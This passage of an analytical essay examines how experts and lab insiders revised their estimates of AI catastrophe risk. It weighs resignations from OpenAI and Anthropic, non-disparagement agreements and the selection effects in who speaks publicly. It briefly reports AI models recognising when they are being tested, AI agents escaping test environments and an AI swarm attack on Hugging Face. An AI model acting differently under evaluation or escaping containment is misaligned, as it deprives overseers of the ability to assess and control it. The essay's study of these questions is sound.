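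The writer remained as pessimistic as before about current alignment techniques, which is to say very pessimistic. Reactions to the incidents of 2026 had encouraged the writer, though, so pessimism about institutions had eased in some ways and grown in others.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a larger change of feeling. Its writer, who works for an organization focused on AI safety, had put the risk at 5–15%, mostly on instinct. After the attack on Hugging Face, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responded, but thought a response more likely than not. The post gives no new percentage.

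Its reasons are both technical and institutional. The writer decided that public chatbots behaved well because of fragile outer safeguards, which hid how little the companies had aligned the underlying models. The writer also found the companies "even more reckless" than had seemed possible, despite having already distrusted them. But the writer says the earlier estimate came partly from a lack of technical understanding and partly from wanting a position that was emotionally bearable, which is close to what Carlsmith described in 2023. The rise was therefore partly a response to new evidence and partly a correction of a figure the writer had never quite believed.

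A third writer, by contrast, had lowered their estimate from about 5% to about 1% some time after the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. The reasons were mostly social: the public was coming to dislike AI, revenue was spreading across many companies, which would make them easier for governments to control, and AI seemed likely to arrive slowly enough for regulators to catch up. The writer also wondered whether training on human text had made models better aligned than one might expect, but considered this uncertain.

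A fall from 5% to 1% is justified only if the evidence is about five times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. A commenter couldn't see how the listed reasons added up to that much. The writer called both figures "vibes", so perhaps they are too rough to support much calculation. Still, the account shows that institutional evidence could make people more hopeful, and that public opinion and governments could outweigh the labs.

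| Who and when | Technical problem | Institutions | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2022 and January 2026 | Hopeful, then more so | Left OpenAI in 2024 over its priorities | Newer models misbehave less in tests |
| Hubinger, November 2025 and September 2026 | Hard and unsolved | Danger depends on proper safeguards | The hardest parts are still ahead |
| Christiano, April 2023 and September 2026 | 22% chance of takeover, later a "meaningful risk" very soon | 24 further points for other disasters in 2023 | None for the later statement |
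| Yudkowsky, 2022, and with Soares, 2025 | Extremely hard at both dates | Inadequate, but better labs would not be enough | Nobody can inspect or fix an AI's goals |
| Scaling-policy co-author, April 2026 | Ambitious research has disappointed | Voluntary commitments unlikely to hold | Weaker policies at most labs |
| Writer with eleven claims, 2025 and 2026 | Very pessimistic, unchanged | Better reactions to incidents, less trust in insiders | Change of method |
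| Writer of the swarm post, 2026 | More pessimistic | More pessimistic | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Writer who went from 5% to 1%, after July 2025 | Uncertain | More hopeful | Public dislike of AI and more time to regulate |

### Who chose to speak?

Counting the table's rows is a poor way to find out which way opinion moved. These people published because they had something to announce, and people whose estimates stay the same seldom write about it. Suppose that among a thousand people, a hundred become more worried, a hundred become less worried and the rest don't change. If 30% of the more worried, 10% of the less worried and 1% of the others write about it, readers will see 48 posts, 30 of them reporting growing worry, even though the group had no overall trend.

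In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released interviews with twelve current and former lab employees, who were also not a representative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed tended to have something to say, and that too many came from safety teams.

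Even the choice to attend an event can strongly skew a sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before anyone spoke, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. The study team attributed much of the gap to who chose to attend, though they had also changed the question's wording and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

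Several of the personal accounts were also written after the attack on Hugging Face, so they are better evidence about the incidents of 2026 than about the shortened tests and rewritten policies of 2023–2025. The scaling-policy co-author wrote before the attack, so that account is more useful for judging the earlier conduct.

Asking the same people repeatedly avoids most of this. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 2.4% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. That was higher than in earlier rounds, so even this sceptical group had become somewhat more worried. But these forecasts give only the probability of an outcome, and a forecaster could have raised the figure because of the labs, the technology or the shorter time available.

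The panel's comments show how hard it would be to split the figure afterwards. Anthropic had voluntarily held back a powerful model, Mythos. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters who expected early government restrictions took this as a sign that models had become dangerous. Those who expected late restrictions argued that governments would do less if companies restrained themselves. The same restraint could therefore make a forecaster more confident in a lab, more worried about its technology and less hopeful about regulation.

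## Why did lab insiders and outsiders draw different conclusions?

Lab employees see things that outside forecasters don't, such as unreleased models and refused requests for resources. Between 2024 and 2026, several of them resigned and explained why, while colleagues who had seen much the same stayed. The resignations should worry everyone else if those who left had learned something alarming in private, but they are less informative if those people had only lost hopes that outsiders never had.

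### The board that fired Altman

In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that oversaw OpenAI fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. VentureBeat reports that he soon returned at the urging of investors including Microsoft, and the board resigned.

In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Sam Altman, accused him of withholding information for years and of "outright lying to the board". According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, her examples included his failure to tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* notes that Altman later appeared to accept the claim about ChatGPT.

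Toner's account shows how an insider can become sure of something that outsiders can't confirm. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that Altman always had an innocuous explanation for any single case, but that after years of such cases the four directors who fired him no longer believed him. Suppose each case was only 1.3 times as likely if he was misleading the board as if he was honest but busy. Ten unrelated cases would multiply the odds that he was misleading the board by almost 14, while an outsider who had heard about only two should multiply those odds by about 1.7. The outsider should also allow for the possibility that Toner chose her strongest examples.

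Her complaint was about Altman's honesty, so it bears on institutional pessimism but hardly on the difficulty of alignment. Outsiders could learn more from what happened next. The board used its power to fire him as chief executive, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. This gave anyone who had counted on the board as a safeguard a reason to worry more, regardless of who was telling the truth about Altman.

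### What the leavers said they had learned

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He told Vox the next month that he had "joined with substantial hope that OpenAI would rise to the occasion" as AGI came closer, but had gradually lost trust in its leaders. VentureBeat reports that he had expected the company to invest more in safety research as its systems improved. He also told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described a change in his view of the company, but didn't claim that alignment had turned out to be harder than he had thought.

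Explaining his resignation on 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that much more of the company's effort should go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. In the same posts, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, he called these problems "quite hard to get right". This technical judgement was probably not new for someone who had led a team working on them. Since he later became more hopeful about alignment, his resignation was evidence about OpenAI's priorities, not of growing technical pessimism.

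Miles Brundage had advised OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. Without those qualifications, the quote sounds like an accusation.

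He gave mostly practical reasons for leaving. OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too tight for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be independent, and had already told the executives and the board what gaps he saw. He still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He did describe one change of mind, which was that he had come to think policymakers wouldn't act unless somebody persuaded them the matter was urgent.

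Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Fortune, 2025). He blamed a "really bad equilibrium" among all the labs, in which even a lab that wanted to be responsible had to worry about others cutting corners to catch up. Cotra had expected similar pressure in 2022. Readers who already agreed with her mainly learned that someone who had worked under this pressure thought it was real.

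Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how high the stakes were. He thought people at Anthropic had absorbed this, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be responsible.

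His accusation of irresponsibility was more of a forecast than it seemed. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners if the pressure continued. He was more concrete about the technology, saying that models could now tell when someone was testing them and that this had become "just a daily fact" of the work. He thought current models posed no risk of extinction, but expected that to change within a few years. His views of the company and the technology therefore both seem to have mattered to his decision, whereas Kokotajlo and Leike left mainly over the company.

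### Those who stayed, joined or shrugged

Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him about the danger and kept their jobs. Hubinger backed him publicly, though he also said Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that developers only have methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

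Paul Christiano, who shares such fears, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week Coxon resigned, according to Axios. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also wrote that a real loss of control was possible if nobody acted.

The people who left and the people who stayed disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a lab, but not necessarily about the risk. Someone who expects the race to continue regardless may want careful people at the front of it, while Coxon thought that reasoning kept the race going. An outsider who assumes that everyone who resigns expects catastrophe, and that everyone who stays doesn't, will misread both groups.

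Some outsiders were unmoved because they had expected little from the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI*, placed the events of May 2024 in "a longstanding pattern" at the company. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) called Coxon's message "not-at-all breaking news", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said something similar. The public reacted far more strongly to Coxon than to them, and Lichtenberg attributed this to timing, since AI agents had recently been escaping from test environments.

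Other outsiders, such as the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, were unmoved because they thought AGI was decades away and the danger overhyped. If they were right, it hardly mattered yet whether a lab neglected research on controlling AGI. Like Ella, who thought haste added only four points to the risk if alignment was easy, they could believe everything said about OpenAI's priorities without becoming much more worried.

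### Did insiders know more?

Private information explains some of the disagreement about the companies. Leike knew how often OpenAI's leaders had refused his team computing power, and Toner knew what Altman had told the board, while outsiders had to take their word for it. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what it released. Brundage's account of limits on publishing partly supports this, though he was more sympathetic to the reasons for them.

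The case that insiders knew more than the public is weaker for the technology. Brundage wrote in 2024 that there was no large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use, and that public information was enough to justify urgency. His point had become less true by September 2026, when OpenAI revealed an unreleased model more powerful than its flagship, according to Axios. But Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believed.

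Insiders sometimes relied on public events even when judging the companies themselves. Kokotajlo said the board crisis "sort of sealed the deal" because OpenAI had lost three directors focused on AGI safety. He also admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. He had seen roughly what a newspaper reader had, but it changed his life more than the reader's, partly because he had expected more.

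People who join a lab to make it safer presumably think they can, and those who think it hopeless mostly don't apply. Insiders therefore tend to start with more trust to lose. Kokotajlo called OpenAI's behaviour "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, companies would test for dangers and agree on thresholds, and governments would then model laws on those commitments. But he was disappointed, not surprised, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, in August 2024. In two years he had moved from Dan's position to something like Clara's, and by then he could learn little from more bad news about OpenAI.

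### Money, loyalty and who is left

Kokotajlo thinks incentives shape what employees consider reasonable. He isn't surprised when a company's staff conclude that humanity would benefit if their own company won the race, since the incentives favour that conclusion. The financial stakes are large. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

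Marks reported that more senior employees at AI developers are more concerned. If money simply made people complacent, one would expect the opposite, since senior staff usually own the most shares. Money and loyalty may instead affect what employees think should be done about the risk. Someone can admit to a 10% chance of extinction and still conclude that the safest course is for their own employer to build the technology first. That conclusion is convenient for them, but it could still be correct.

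People who leave labs have incentives too. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before they would have vested, so he did not stand to gain as a shareholder from exaggerating the power of its models. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized that company at least as harshly. But his post made him famous, and he told an interviewer that he might go into independent commentary or auditing. According to Time, Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about $2 million so that he could speak freely. Sacrifices like these are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong about a company.

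Departures can also create a gap between insiders' and outsiders' views without anybody changing their mind. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety, of whom about 16 remained in August 2024. If half of the 30 had trusted the leadership, and two of those people left along with 12 of the doubters, then 13 of the 16 who remained (81%) would trust the leadership, compared with two of the 14 who left (14%). A journalist who interviewed both groups would find that current and former staff saw the company very differently, even though none of them had learned anything new.

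A fairer survey would include everyone who did safety work at a lab in a given year, wherever they work now. Without one, current staff will probably sound more trusting of the lab, and former staff less trusting, than that whole group would.

### Agreements that kept people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) traces the practice to at least 2017. Under the later agreements, people who refused could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. The post estimates that over 500 people may have signed, and identifies only five who had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the promise.

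Altman apologized on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause threatening to do so. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that, days later, Vox obtained documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that contained the threat. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, so the fact that nobody lost their shares is only a partial defence.

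OpenAI emailed some former employees to say it was releasing them from their agreements or didn't intend to enforce them. One hesitated to say this publicly because the email had not lifted the ban on mentioning that an agreement existed. He wrote back to ask for permission and got it.

People disagree about how much criticism the agreements prevented. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, argued that *Non-Disparagement Canaries* had read one clause too broadly, and that the clause only prohibited stealing the company's business relationships. Another former employee, who later worked with METR, had signed an agreement and assumed it still allowed reasonable, factual criticism. This person thought criticism was discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality rules, the fear that a lab would stop collaborating or make life harder for friends there, and the wish to remain a neutral expert. If so,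 cancelling the agreements removed only some of the reasons former employees held back criticism.

While OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were secret, outsiders struggled to interpret both silence and praise from departing employees. William Saunders of the Superalignment team, posting as William_S, announced in 2024 that he had resigned in February, and answered "No comment" when someone asked why. Readers guessed that he wasn't free to explain. When Ilya Sutskever left that May, he called the company's progress miraculous and said he was confident about its future, according to Fortune (2024). He may have meant every word, but outsiders couldn't tell how much weight to give his praise when the company made departing employees promise not to criticize it.

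On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and Saunders was among those who signed by name. They wrote that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public didn't, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning anyone except the companies themselves. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

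The signatories disclosed no specific danger, so the letter is stronger evidence that labs were withholding bad news than of what that news was. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences even after Altman's apology. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

### Correcting for the filter

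An observer who receives filtered reports has to account for who leaves a lab and what they are free to say afterwards. In an invented example, 20% of safety staff at a careless lab quit over safety in a year, compared with 2% at a careful lab. Other staff leave both labs for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, and one in ten of them criticizes the lab's safety work when leaving. People who quit over safety always say so if they are free to speak.

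Dan initially put the chance that labs cut safety under pressure at 30% and the chance of catastrophe at 14.5%. The table shows his new estimate after one researcher quits over safety at a lab he considers typical.

| Staff who leave for ordinary reasons each year | Leavers are free to speak, and this one criticizes the lab | Nobody may speak, and this one gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Likelihood ratio 7, estimate 21.3% | Likelihood ratio 2.5, estimate 17.8% |
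| 40% | Likelihood ratio 4, estimate 19.5% | Likelihood ratio 1.4, estimate 15.7% |

The researcher leaves for the same reason in all four cases. Dan's estimate rises by almost seven points if leavers can speak and few people leave, but by little more than one if leavers can't speak and many people leave. When he can't hear the reason, he has to allow that the researcher may have left for a better offer, which becomes more likely as ordinary turnover rises.

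If employees who leave are free to speak and one of them has no complaint, Dan's estimate shouldn't change, because that is equally likely at both kinds of lab. Before May 2024, many outsiders probably read unexplained departures from OpenAI this way. Once they learned about the agreements, they should have reinterpreted those departures as mild evidence of carelessness and stopped taking comfort from how few former employees had criticized the company.

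The same correction applies to the critics who did speak. When speaking out is banned under heavy penalties, people with moderate complaints have the most reason to keep quiet, so public complaints will be unusually severe. Kokotajlo, Leike and Saunders also left the same company within a few months of each other, so Dan should treat their accounts as overlapping evidence.

### How much does a departure reveal?

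People change jobs often in a field where their skills are scarce, so OpenAI's loss of 14 of about 30 AGI safety staff in a matter of months may be less drastic than it sounds. There seems to be no public figure for the company's ordinary turnover over the same period. Brundage called his six years there "pretty long by OpenAI standards", but the company had grown so much that most of his colleagues can't have been there long.

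If each of the 30 had a 20% chance of leaving through ordinary turnover over the period, the chance of losing at least 14 would be about 0.1%. It would be about 4% if each had a 30% chance of leaving, and 29% at 40%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't, since a popular leader's resignation or a rival's recruiting can start a run of departures. Even so, ordinary turnover would have to be very high to account for most of the loss.

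The count comes from one former employee who had already fallen out with the company, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. But Goldman names ten of the people who left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Schulman was expected to take over Leike's work when Leike resigned in May, but by August Schulman had left too.

A departure is also weaker evidence about the industry than about the company. When Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI lost his work on alignment, but he continued it at Anthropic. Someone worried mainly about OpenAI should therefore give such moves more weight than someone estimating the risk from all labs.

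OpenAI defended itself by saying it had reorganized its safety work. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the people who stayed after the Superalignment team ended could work on similar projects in other teams. In May 2024 OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. When Brundage left, the economists on his team moved to OpenAI's new chief economist and the rest joined other groups. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took his exit as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead, but Brundage was more relaxed about it and helped hand over some projects.

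A reorganization does no harm if the people, computing power and authority to object all move to the new teams. That may be what happened to Brundage's group, but it poorly describes Superalignment, which had lost both leaders and had struggled to get computing power. The new committee could improve oversight at the top, but it couldn't do the missing research. OpenAI's defence would have been much stronger if it had published how many people worked on controlling future systems, and how much computing power they had, before and after each change.
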